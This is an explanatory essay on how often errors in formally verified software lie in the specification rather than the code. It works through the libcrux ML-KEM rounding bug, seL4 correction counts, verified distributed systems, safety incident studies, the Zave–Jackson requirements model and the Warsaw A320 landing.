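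Nethermind took on only the arithmetic and logical instructions and had correct theorems for 40 of 41. Succinct had correct theorems for 11 of its 21. Each theorem also covers only a single step. Any conclusion about a whole run depends on the machinery that links the rows together and keeps memory consistent, which the announcement listed as unverified. Gunton credits Succinct with listing its assumptions but finds "significant misleading statements" in the announcement. He adds that the Lean files do not record which version of SP1 they describe, so readers can't tell exactly which machine the 51 theorems are about.

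### A rounding constant in libcrux

The company Cryspen develops libcrux, a cryptographic library written in the programming language Rust. One of the methods it implements is ML-KEM, with which two parties can agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper has a quantum computer. The US standards body NIST defines ML-KEM in a document called FIPS 203. Cryspen uses a tool called hax to translate its Rust code into F*, where it compares the code with a specification. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) showed that this specification contained a wrong formula. (The title uses the name of a company that Cryspen later spun off.)

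ML-KEM calculates with whole numbers from 0 to 3328, the remainders after division by q = 3329. To save space, it compresses some of them to d bits and later scales them back up. FIPS 203 defines the decompressed value of x as qx/2^d, rounded to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round by adding half the divisor, dividing, and discarding the remainder. The divisor here is 2^d, so the right formula is

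⌊(3329x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Compression goes the other way and divides by 3329, so there the number to add is 1664. The author of the specification used 1664 for both:

⌊(3329x + 1664) / 2^d⌋

For d = 1 and x = 1, the specification gives ⌊4993/2⌋ = 2496, and the standard gives ⌊3330/2⌋ = 1665.

The two formulas give different results for every input when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10. At d = 10, for example, the specification adds 1664 where the standard adds 512. The difference, 1152, is larger than the divisor, 1024, so the result is always too big by at least 1. Symbolic Software claims that the results also differ for every input at d = 11, but there the difference is only 640 and the divisor is 2048, so the result changes only if the remainder in the correct calculation is at least 1408. Because 3329 is odd, the remainder takes each value from 0 to 2047 exactly once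 as x runs over its 2048 possible values. The results therefore differ for only 640 of the 2048 inputs. The first is x = 2, where the specification gives 4 instead of 3.

| d | Possible inputs | Specification's result for x = 0 (should be 0) | Inputs with a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 832 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 104 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 52 | 32 |
| 10 | 1024 | 1 | 1024 |
| 11 | 2048 | 0 | 640 |

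The specification is still wrong, but the critics' error shows that a person can get this formula wrong while correcting someone else's mistake in it.

One natural check would not have caught the error. Decompressing a number and then compressing the result should return the original number, and it still does with the wrong formula, for every input and all five values of d. At d = 1, for instance, the wrong formula decompresses 0 to 832, which compresses back to 0, but 833 compresses to 1. ML-KEM deliberately adds small random errors to these numbers, so an error of +1 would turn the 0 into a 1, whereas with the right formula a 0 survives errors of up to 832. Anyone who had built ML-KEM from this specification would have found the error quickly.

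Cryspen's Rust code uses the right formula, but from August 2024 the specification used a different one. F* did not detect the mismatch because the proof linking the code to the specification was in a module that the build process "admitted", which means that F* accepted the statements in it without checking them. The code and the specification give different numbers for x = 0, so no sound proof could show that they are equal. This contradicts Symbolic Software's argument that even complete, fully checked proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. An attempt to complete the proof would probably have exposed the mismatch, and somebody would then have compared both formulas with FIPS 203.

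Apple's engineers found a similar mismatch, but in their case the fault was in the code. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that they discovered a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA, a related method for digital signatures, while verifying their code against the official standards. The code would have produced incorrect output in rare cases, and conventional tests would probably not have revealed the error.

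The libcrux specification had a second false formula, from the same day. ML-KEM handles polynomials in an ordinary form and in a transformed form that makes multiplication faster. During encryption, the program must convert a product from the transformed form back to the ordinary form before adding other polynomials to it. The specification omitted this conversion. The Rust code performs it, and an English comment beside the code describes it correctly, but the formal postcondition a few lines away contains the same mistake as the specification. F* had checked that function only in "lax" mode, which does not prove postconditions.

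Symbolic Software also found a false lemma, according to which a function that extracts 12-bit numbers, from 0 to 4095, returns only 0 or 1. The error was in a proof, not in a specification, because the theorem that relied on the lemma gave the right range. F* would have rejected the lemma, but the build process skipped the module containing it by default because checking that module was slow.

A third false specification was in the proofs for ML-DSA. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026) quotes a definition that should multiply x by y but multiplies x by itself. The proofs hide this definition from F*'s automated solver, which works from a few unproved axioms about ordinary multiplication, such as the rule that multiplying by a power of two shifts the binary digits to the left. For 3 times 2, the definition gives 9 and the axiom gives 6, so a solver that used both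 could prove anything from the contradiction. Symbolic Software concludes that the solver would accept incorrect code. That seems too strong, because as long as the definition stays hidden, the solver has only the axioms, and those are true of the multiplication that the processor performs. The danger is that a later proof will reveal the definition to the solver.

### Cryspen's account of its guarantees

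These findings came out of a public dispute between Symbolic Software and Cryspen. Symbolic Software had published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries on 5 February 2026. According to Symbolic Software (2026), Cryspen blocked its account on GitHub, which hosts the code, and later accused it of publishing without leaving time for repairs. Symbolic Software sells cryptographic audits and has promoted a rival to one of Cryspen's other libraries, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. Readers can check the arithmetic in the code it quotes, so those quotations matter more than its characterisation of Cryspen.

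Cryspen's fullest answer is *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), a post of 12 February by the company's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who by his critics' account had also committed the faulty ML-KEM specification. He describes libcrux as a young library in pre-release and writes that not all of it is verified. He says that the guarantees extend only to the verified modules, and that users also have to trust F*, hax, the Rust compiler and the system libraries. He warns that compilers can turn constant-time code into code whose timing depends on secrets, and that Cryspen does not prove that the compiled program runs in constant time. He advises anyone for whom timing attacks are crucial to talk to the company before using libcrux. He also volunteers that the specifications of HACL*, an older library he worked on, had twice needed correcting.

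His post also contains the sentence that Symbolic Software set out to refute: "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". He wrote it before Symbolic Software's post about the ML-KEM specification, so he wasn't denying those errors. If "code" means the Rust program that people run, the errors don't contradict his sentence, because in both cases the program was right and the mistake was in the specification.

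Bhargavan writes that Cryspen must reverify all the code before merging any proposed change, but Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated run that switched on the checking of slow modules. Cryspen's public status file nevertheless listed one of those modules, and the module with the unchecked linking proof, as verified for correctness. Cryspen's description of the package, *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024), also presented serialization and the high-level algorithms as formally verified. An earlier article by Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues, *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (2024), explained how they proved the code functionally correct, but the faulty specification file dates from more than six months later. Bhargavan's post announces that Cryspen has started rewriting its documentation to be more exact.

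So the wrong formulas put users of libcrux in little danger. They are more troubling as evidence that nobody had run proofs the documentation listed as complete. Bhargavan's post would have given users a fair idea of what kinds of things might be unverified, but they would have had to read the build files to learn which modules those were.

Cryspen responded to faults in the running code, but does not appear to have replied publicly about the wrong specifications. *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), a Cryspen security advisory first published on 12 February, credits Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software with reporting two of the faults. In March the company fixed two more in ML-DSA and credited him again. One was a signature check whose limit was about twice as high as it should have been, so no signature could fail it. That code had no checked proof, so the fault is little evidence about specifications.

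*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) collects thirteen faults in Cryspen's libraries and uses its title phrase for the gap between what developers claim to have verified and what they have verified. Nine of the faults were in unverified code, and the other four are the three false specifications and the false lemma. The paper also finds the same types of failure in the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library, although the two projects differ considerably in how clearly they document what they have and haven't verified and in whether they routinely run their proofs. A follow-up, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), examines whether hax translates Rust faithfully.

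## How often the error lies in the specification

Smith held that when a proof attempt fails, there is no more reason to trust the specification than the program. Whether specifications are as likely to be wrong as code depends on what one counts. One measure is the number of errors per line. Another, the closest to what Smith meant, is how often the specification rather than the program turns out to be at fault when a proof attempt fails. A third is where the remaining errors are after a proof succeeds. These measures can give different answers. If people made mistakes at the same rate per line in both texts, but the specification was a tenth as long as the program, it would contain only one in eleven of the errors.

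### Naur's text-formatting problem

In 1969 the computer scientist Peter Naur published a small program that breaks a text into lines. Lines may break only at a blank or a newline, no line may exceed a given length, and each line must hold as much as possible. According to *On formalism in specifications* (2016), Naur gave a proof that the program satisfied its requirements.

Reviewers later found seven errors in about 25 lines. Burt Leavenworth pointed out in 1970 that the output usually starts with an unwanted blank. Ralph London found three more errors in 1971, corrected them and formally proved his own version. In 1975 John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart found another three that London had missed despite his proof.

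It is hard to say whether some of these errors lie in the program or in the specification. One of the three London found was that the program never stops unless it meets a word that is too long for a line. One of those Goodenough and Gerhart found was that it doesn't print the last word unless a blank or newline follows it. Any user would want the program to stop and to print the last word, so one can blame the program, but one can also blame the specification, because Naur's statement of the task didn't say how a text ends.

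Goodenough and Gerhart wrote a longer and more careful specification in English, and ten years later Bertrand Meyer criticised that one too. *The seven sins of a specifier* (Meyer, 1985) sorts the faults of specifications into types. Silence means that the specification leaves out a feature of the problem, as Naur's did with the end of the text. Contradiction means that two parts define a feature in incompatible ways, and ambiguity means that readers can interpret one part in at least two ways. Noise is text that carries no relevant information. Overspecification describes a feature of a possible solution instead of the problem. Meyer recommended formal notation, which removes most ambiguity and sometimes allows a machine to detect a contradiction, but silence is just as hard to see in a formal text as in an English one.

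Naur's program shows that a short program and a short specification can both be wrong even after several experts have read them and one has written a formal proof. We can't use this case to estimate how often that happens, since people kept returning to the program because it had so many errors.

### Corrections during the seL4 proof

The seL4 project provides better data because its developers counted the changes on both sides of the proof. Klein and colleagues (2009) describe an executable specification between the abstract specification and the C code. It adds the data structures and algorithms, and a tool translated it into Isabelle from a prototype written in Haskell. The verifiers first proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one, and then that the C code refines the executable one.

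The first of these proofs led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest only made the proof more convenient. People who used the kernel in student projects or adapted it to another processor found 16 defects in the C code before verification started in earnest. The verifiers then found 144 more.

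These figures allow a rough error rate, if one assumes that half of the changes to each specification related to bugs:

| Description | Lines people wrote | Corrections related to bugs | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 (Isabelle) | about 150 | 31 |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | about 100 | 18 |
| C code | 8,700 (C) | 160 | 18 |

The three languages are not equally compact. Counting lines in the Isabelle versions of all three, which have 4,900, 13,000 and 15,000 lines, gives rates of 31, 8 and 11. By either count, the abstract specification needed more corrections per line than the code did.

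The exact ratio doesn't mean much. One bug may have required changes in several places, or in both specifications. A line of an abstract specification also expresses more than a line of C. The C programmers had an advantage too, because they worked from a detailed specification that the verifiers had already worked through. Klein and colleagues report that none of the bugs in the C stage were deep. Most were typos, misreadings of the specification, or places somebody forgot to update when the specification changed. The bugs in the first stage were more serious: missing checks on user input, side effects that broke an invariant in the middle of an operation, and assumptions that were too strong.

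The count also leaves out any mistake about what users want if it was in both the abstract specification and the code, because the proof gave nobody a reason to change either.

The two proofs differed in which side was more often at fault. In the first, 60% of the changes were to the abstract specification, which fits Smith's view that the specification deserves no special trust. In the second, the verifiers found 144 defects in the code and made only 34 changes to the specifications to record limits of the implementation that users should know about, such as the maximum size of an identifier. (Another 54 changes to the code and 44 to the specifications made the proof easier.) The executable specification had already been checked in the first proof, so the verifiers had good reason to suspect the code first.

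In SP1 and libcrux, by contrast, the specifications had more known faults than the code they described, probably because people had been running the code, which they cannot do with a theorem. So when a proof fails, the error seems more likely to be in whichever of the two has been tested less, and that will often be the specification if it is new.

Klein and colleagues accept a cynic's point that a proof about an implementation shows only that it has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They reply in part that the abstract specification uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the code in the same notation. That is a good reason to prefer reviewing the specification, but it needed about as many corrections as the code, so a reviewer shouldn't expect it to be free of errors just because it is short.

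### Errors that remain after a proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for errors that remained in three systems after verification. A distributed system is a group of computers that must work together even when some of them crash or the network loses messages. The three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, were research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the systems with duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and other conditions that a real machine can produce.

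They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the operating system | 11 | Verdi's server crashed if a client's request arrived in two pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | If someone interrupted IronFleet's prover, the tool reported no errors |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out a repeated request twice |
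| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The most impressive result is that the researchers found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, though they looked for them specifically. Protocols are the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and they are notoriously hard to implement. When the researchers analyzed known bugs in mature unverified systems, they found many at the protocol level.

Both specification bugs could let faulty code pass verification. When a client gets no answer, it sends its request again, so servers need to recognise duplicates. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the check off, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that, as they understood linearizability, the property they claimed, it did not include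 handling duplicates. They added a comment to the code to say so. Readers can reasonably disagree about whether this is a bug, but an application that relied on each request taking effect only once would have got wrong results from a server that repeated requests, as the specification allowed.

The other one was in a test application for Chapar. The application was supposed to check that anyone who could see a post announcing a new photo could also see the photo. The programmer wrote the name of the post where the name of the photo should have been, so the check repeated a condition that was already true and could never fail.

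Two out of 16 is a small share, but the count depends on how broadly one defines "specification". Fonseca and colleagues attribute all 11 shim bugs to a mismatch between what the shim did and the behavior the verified code relied on, which they call a low-level specification. In Chapar, for instance, the proof covered an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but the shim sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. One could fix this by changing the shim or by basing the proof on an unreliable network. On a broad definition, then, 13 of the 16 bugs involve a specification that didn't match something outside the proof, though only two concern what the system was supposed to do.

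The study covered three systems, and Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising from so few. They also concentrated on the source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs elsewhere. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of course notes, describes a few more specification problems but doesn't count them. In FSCQ, a verified file system, the specification of a function for saving data to disk didn't match what some users expected, and it left open which error codes the system should return.

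Csmith's tests of CompCert gave similar results. Csmith generates random C programs, and testers compile each one with several compilers and compare the results. According to the MIT notes, this turned up no bugs in CompCert's verified core and some in the unverified parts. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues, who built Csmith, also found a gap in a specification. CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor put no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits, so the compiler could produce an instruction that the processor doesn't have. The assembler, which turns instructions into binary, rejected it, so nobody got a program that silently misbehaved. But this method can miss errors in a specification. If CompCert's formal definition of C had contained a misreading that the makers of the other compilers shared, all the compilers would have produced the same result and the tests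 would have shown no difference.

HACL*, the older cryptographic library that Bhargavan worked on, has the longest record. It consists of about 245,000 lines of verified F*, from which a compiler generates some 135,000 lines of low-level code, plus 1,800 lines of unverified C. The developers corrected a specification twice between 2017 and 2026. Both times they also had to change the code and the proofs, which suggests that the code had faithfully followed a wrong specification. Users more commonly found bugs in the unverified C, for example in code that handles differences in byte order between processors. Bhargavan doesn't say how many of those bugs there were, and he is describing his own project, but Firefox and Linux both use the generated code, so many outsiders have had a chance to find mistakes.

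More recent counts show the same pattern. Of the thirteen faults that Kobeissi collected from Cryspen's libraries in 2026, nine were in unverified code and three were in specifications. In these projects, then, most of the known remaining errors were in unverified code, often right next to the verified part, and specification errors came second.

Counting errors by location can still obscure a specification's role in them. Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, studied ZooKeeper, a widely used system that helps groups of servers coordinate. They had written its official specifications in TLA+, a language that describes a system as a series of steps, and they used a model checker, a program that explores the states those steps can lead to. In the specification, a server recorded the number of the current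 leadership period, saved its missing data and sent a reply in a single step. The Java code does these things separately, with a different thread saving the data, so a server can crash partway through, in a state that the specification doesn't contain.

When Ouyang and colleagues split such steps up, they found six severe bugs. All six were in the code, and the maintainers accepted the fixes, so a simple tally would count none of them as specification errors. Yet anyone who relied on the coarser specification would have missed them. Adding detail also makes a specification harder to check, and even the coarser one was too large for the model checker to explore fully in ten days with three servers. They also looked at the TLA+ specifications of five other systems, including MongoDB and etcd, and found that these often leave out what happens between threads on the same computer.

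### Spacecraft and industrial control systems

Few safety-critical systems have been formally verified, so studies of their failures are evidence about specifications in general. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classified 87 errors from Voyager and 122 from Galileo as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects.

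For each error she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake led to it, and what flaw in the process made that mistake likely. In about half of the cases (52% for Voyager and 47% for Galileo), the software performed a required function incorrectly. In others it lacked an operation, such as a check that input was reasonable, used a wrong value in a condition, or interacted wrongly with another component. The most common human mistake behind all of these except the interface errors was failing to recognise or understand the requirements. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors of that kind.

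Lutz's categories overlap, so her study doesn't show that most errors are in the specification, though people sometimes cite studies like it as evidence of that. The same error can count as both incorrect code and a misunderstood requirement. If the programmer misread a written requirement, a proof against a faithful formal version of it would have exposed the error, but a proof would not have helped if nobody had written the requirement down. Lutz did find that safety-related errors more often came from inadequate requirements, and other errors more often from the design phase. She counted errors and not lines, so her results don't measure the rate at which people make mistakes in specifications or in code.

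In a review of spacecraft software, NASA (2013) similarly reported that most of 130 root causes came from an inadequate understanding of "the requirements and design of a function or interface", not from coding errors. That phrase combines requirements and design, so we can't tell from it how many of the 130 a perfect specification would have prevented.

Prokop, in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, looked at 55 incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace. Her teams judged that only 16% were ordinary programming errors, and that none came from a compiler, programming language or operating system. In 40% of the incidents, extra code could have prevented the problem. Prokop advises against equating missing code with missing requirements, because real requirements are seldom detailed enough to cover such cases. In 2007, F-22 fighters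 had a software failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment. She asks whether there should have been a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the problem.

Some incidents are hard to classify even with careful definitions. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 after a mix-up between metric and imperial units. Prokop's table lists this as a data error rather than as missing code or a programming error, but someone else could easily call it a failure to follow an interface specification.

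The highest figure for specifications comes from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator for safety at work. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives its breakdown of the primary causes of 34 incidents involving control systems:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents (calculated from the share) |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
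| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

So specifications caused three times as many incidents as design and implementation. But with only 34 incidents, the true share caused by specifications could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%, even if HSE had drawn them at random. It didn't. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) uses case studies to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, which suits a safety guide but is a poor way to estimate a frequency. The analysis also dates from the first edition in 1995.

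HSE's "specification" is broader than a formal statement of what a program must do. It covers the functions a safety system needs and how reliable they must be, and the systems include valves and sensors as well as software. IPESearch's *Endress Hauser safety system design* describes the same 44% as cases where someone specified the wrong equipment for the application, a mistake an engineer can make even when no program is involved.

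### Why the specification's share rises

All of these studies counted errors that had survived earlier checks. The incidents HSE studied happened despite tests before commissioning, the errors Lutz studied turned up late in development, and Fonseca and colleagues examined systems that already had proofs. Tests and proofs mostly compare a program with its specification, so they remove errors in code more effectively than errors in the specification. Specification errors therefore make up a larger share of those that remain, even if the quality of the specification hasn't changed.

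Suppose a system starts with 90 errors in its code and 10 in its specification. Verifiers remove 85 of the code errors, and while struggling with the proof they also notice and correct 4 of the specification errors. That leaves 5 errors in the code, all in unverified parts, and 6 in the specification. The specification's share of the errors has risen from 10% to 55%, even though its own errors fell from 10 to 6 and the total fell from 100 to 11. Looking only at the percentages could lead someone to conclude that verification had made specifications worse.

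Counts that rely on users' reports are also biased in the opposite direction. They will miss many underspecified and vacuous theorems, because people notice a crash but rarely notice a specification that permits a bad program nobody has written yet. IronFleet's servers handled duplicates properly, so no user would ever have reported the omission in its specification. Fonseca and colleagues found it only because they were studying the specification.

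The evidence for equal error rates per line comes mainly from one project, seL4, where the abstract specification needed more corrections per line than the code. Those figures count corrections, not errors. Smith was right that one can't assume the program is to blame when a proof fails, though once people have tested one side more than the other, the less tested side is more likely to be at fault. The counts don't support the claim that most errors left after a proof are in the specification, unless one includes every mistaken expectation about the shim, the network or the machine. For a better estimate, a project would have to log each error on both sides, and how someone found it, from the first draft until years after the proof is finished.

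## Assumptions about the world that a proof takes as given

A proof that a gate's control program meets its specification doesn't by itself show that the gate keeps anyone out. That conclusion is about the world, so it also needs premises about the world. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson explained how such premises fit together with a specification in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). Zave recalls in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they better understood basic issues, such as what it means to refine a requirement. Gunter, Gunter, Jackson and Zave published a condensed version in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (2000).

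### Requirement, specification and domain assumptions

R, the requirement, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the world. S, the specification, describes how the machine behaves at its boundary with the world. It mentions only events that both sides share, such as a coin dropping into a slot or a motor switching on. K consists of domain assumptions, which are statements about the machine's surroundings that the designers take to be true whatever the machine does. The designers must show that

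K, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that one can deduce what is on its right from what is on its left. Proving that a program meets its specification is a separate step, which establishes S.

K and R are both about the world, and a sentence can belong to either. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which summarises the 1997 definitions, separates them by grammatical mood. K is indicative (how things are) and R is optative (how we would like them to be). University of Washington's *Optative vs. indicative moods* uses the example "everyone on the escalator is wearing shoes". The designers may rely on this if it belongs to K, but if it belongs to R, they have to decide what happens when somebody steps on barefoot.

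Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides, use the example of a city that charges a dollar to enter a park and installs a coin-operated barrier. Let c be the number of coins people have inserted, t the number of times the barrier has turned, and e the number of people who have entered. All three start at 0. A slightly simplified version of the argument is:

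- R: e ≤ c, so the city gets at least a dollar per visitor.
- S: the barrier is unlocked when t < c and locked otherwise.
- K1: a locked barrier does not turn.
- K2: people can enter only through the barrier, and each turn lets in at most one person.

By S and K1, the barrier turns only when t is less than c, so t never exceeds c. By K2, e is at most t. Therefore e ≤ t ≤ c, which gives R.

If a teenager climbs the fence, e can be larger than c, even though the barrier has worked perfectly and the deduction has no mistake. A deduction is valid if no possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. K2 is false in a park with a low fence, so such a park isn't a counterexample. According to the slides, K2 depends on the fence being too tall to jump over and set too deep to burrow under. Someone has to inspect the fence to find out whether K2 is true.

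Zave and Jackson also require a proof that K and S are consistent, which rules out vacuous theorems like the one about SLTI. But the city needs K to be true of this park, and a consistency proof shows only that K could be true of some park.

If the designers can't deduce the requirement R, Godfrey and colleagues say they can make the machine do more, assume more about the world, or require less. Suppose the gate at a railway crossing must be down whenever a train is in the crossing, and the machine starts lowering it when a train is 200 metres away. To complete the proof, the designers can assume that the gate takes 10 seconds to close and that trains travel slower than 72 km/h, so they cover less than 200 metres in that time. A train at 100 km/h would arrive after about 7 seconds, with the gate still moving. The designers could instead have moved the sensor further out, but that costs money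 and adding an assumption doesn't. In their slides, Godfrey and colleagues also ask whether cars already on the tracks have time to leave, which the requirement doesn't mention.

David Parnas and Jan Madey's four-variable model of 1995 is similar. Jackson (2006) summarises it in *What can we expect from program verification?* The variables are the quantities in the world that the system monitors (M) and controls (C), and the computer's inputs (I) and outputs (O). The relation NAT describes how the environment constrains M and C, and REQ describes what the customer wants of them. IN describes how sensors turn M into I, OUT how actuators turn O into C, and SOF how the software turns I into O. The designers look for a SOF that, together with NAT, IN and OUT, guarantees REQ. So NAT, IN and OUT serve as K, while SOF and REQ correspond roughly to S and R. The model separates assumptions about sensors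 from assumptions about nature, so a reviewer can give each to the right expert. However, its requirements can mention only quantities that the system monitors or controls, whereas in Zave and Jackson's account R can be about people several steps removed from any sensor, such as the pedestrians at a junction with traffic lights.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died. For nine seconds after the first wheels touched down, the aircraft's automatic logic had kept locked the ground spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift, and the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards. Both help to stop an aircraft on the ground but are dangerous in the air.

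Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the rules. If the pilots had selected them, the spoilers extended when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or when the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). The reversers required both shock absorbers to be compressed, whatever the wheel speed. The wheel brakes had a separate rule that depended on how fast the wheels were turning. The flight recorder shows what happened:

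| Time | Distance from start of runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main gear touches down |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose gear touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilots set the reverser levers to full |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main gear registers contact; spoilers and reversers unlock |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully extended |
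| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Full reverse thrust |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

In Zave and Jackson's terms, R has two halves. The spoilers and reversers must stay locked in flight, and they must be available once the aircraft is on the runway. S is the set of rules about loads and wheel speeds. To deduce both halves of R from S, one needs two assumptions:

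- Ka: if the sensors give those readings, the aircraft is on the runway.
- Kb: if the aircraft has landed on the runway, the sensors promptly give those readings.

Ka held at Warsaw, so the locks never opened in the air, but Kb was false for nine seconds, during which the aircraft used up 755 metres of runway.

The main reason was that the wings were still carrying most of the weight. The pilots had added speed because earlier crews had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind, and an unexpectedly strong tailwind increased their ground speed further. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimates that when the nose wheel touched down the wings were holding up 49.5 of the aircraft's 59 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the wheels, too little to compress both shock absorbers, which takes at least 12.6 tonnes. The pilots had also banked to the right against a crosswind,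 so the left gear carried very little.

The wheel-speed condition for the spoilers also failed. The runway was wet and three of the four main tyres were worn, so the wheels probably aquaplaned, sliding on a film of water without gripping. It is less clear whether the water delayed the spoilers, because sources give different rules for when they deploy. By the Main Commission's account, the wheels on both sides had to turn, and the left ones were either touching very lightly or still in the air. If they were in the air, they would not have spun up on a dry runway either. Under Leyman's rule, one main gear on the ground and a wheel speed of 72 knots would have been enough, in which case the water caused the delay. In *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, Ladkin (1995) had to complete the flight manual's description of the brakes as well as formalise it. People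 who study this accident can therefore disagree about S as well as K.

Jackson's version, which Godfrey and colleagues reproduce, is simpler. R is that pilots can engage reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. K consists of two equivalences: the aircraft is moving on the runway if and only if its wheels are turning, and the wheels are turning if and only if a sensor emits pulses. S is that pilots can engage reverse thrust if and only if the sensor emits pulses. R follows by chaining the equivalences, but the first equivalence in K is false when the aircraft is aquaplaning. The example illustrates a valid deduction from a false K, but it simplifies the real aircraft, whose reversers did not depend on wheel speed at all. The false assumption about the real reversers concerned weight.

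Textbooks often use the Warsaw A320 accident to show that software can meet its specification and still fail people. According to O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, an extract from one such textbook, the inquiry showed that the control system had no errors. The commission's wording is more limited. It found that the aircraft was serviceable and that its logic made immediate braking impossible unless certain conditions held. It attributed the accident to the crew's incorrect decisions, and said that design features of the aircraft and gaps in the operations manual had also affected their actions. University of Bielefeld's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw* notes that a later causal analysis highlighted factors that the commission had mentioned but not listed as causes.

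K also covers what pilots do, so it doesn't settle who was to blame. The manual's limit for a tailwind was 10 knots, and the aircraft touched down with about 18. Leyman, who had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, calculates that in a level landing within the airline's limits for speed and tailwind, both shock absorbers would have compressed at once and the aircraft would have stopped after 2,225 metres. Without aquaplaning it would have needed about 2,350 metres. If the spoilers had needed only one main gear and the nose gear on the ground, as on later Airbus models, it would have needed 2,745 metres and stopped just short of the end of the runway. He estimated some of the aerodynamic figures from experience, so the last distance is too close to the runway's length to be sure the aircraft would have stopped in time. He thinks the pilots, the design and the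 weather were all causes, and that it isn't useful to pick one.

### Why the exceptions never run out

One might expect careful designers to write a K with nothing wrong in it. Jackson argues that they can't, because the physical world is not a formal system. Engineers have built computers so that formal reasoning about a running program is reliable. In the division program, the command r := x changes r and leaves q alone, and a verifier can take that as a rule. Nobody has built the weather over Warsaw to follow rules of this kind. Jackson gives four reasons why formal descriptions of the world are imperfect:

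- Terms for things in the world have fuzzy edges. It isn't obvious whether "on the runway" applies to an aircraft with two of its three landing gears down and five-sixths of its weight still on its wings.
- Designers have to approximate quantities that vary continuously.
- There is no limit to the things that might make a statement false. Logicians use "frame conditions" to state that nothing else changes or matters, but nobody can truthfully write one about the physical world.
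- Effects that designers can safely ignore one at a time may matter together. Jackson imagines a machine tool with two motors, each of which works perfectly well, that overloads its power supply when both start at once under full load.

Leaving out a fact does not in itself undermine a proof, because a valid deduction stays valid when further facts are added. Two sentences about the fence are therefore enough for the park if both are true. But the useful sentences are generalisations, and leaving out an exception makes a generalisation false. "An aircraft moving on the runway has turning wheels" needs the qualification "unless it is aquaplaning", then "unless the brakes have locked", "unless a bearing has seized" and so on. At Thule in 1960, the designers had left out the exception for the moon. If Jackson is right, the list of exceptions has no end, so designers have to stop somewhere and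 accept a K that is only nearly true.

This matters more when the system is unfamiliar. Jackson uses engineering historian Walter Vincenti's distinction between normal design, in which engineers know from the start how such a device works and what features it usually has, and radical design, in which they don't. Car makers have had more than 120 years to find the exceptions that matter to cars. The risk is greater when people combine familiar parts in a new way, because experience with each part reveals little about the combination.

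In *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements*, Ladkin and Sieker (2014) accept that perfect completeness would take perfect foresight. They recommend checking requirements for completeness relative to an explicit list of criteria, such as a response to every input that a sensor can produce. A reviewer can finish this check, although choosing the criteria still takes judgement.

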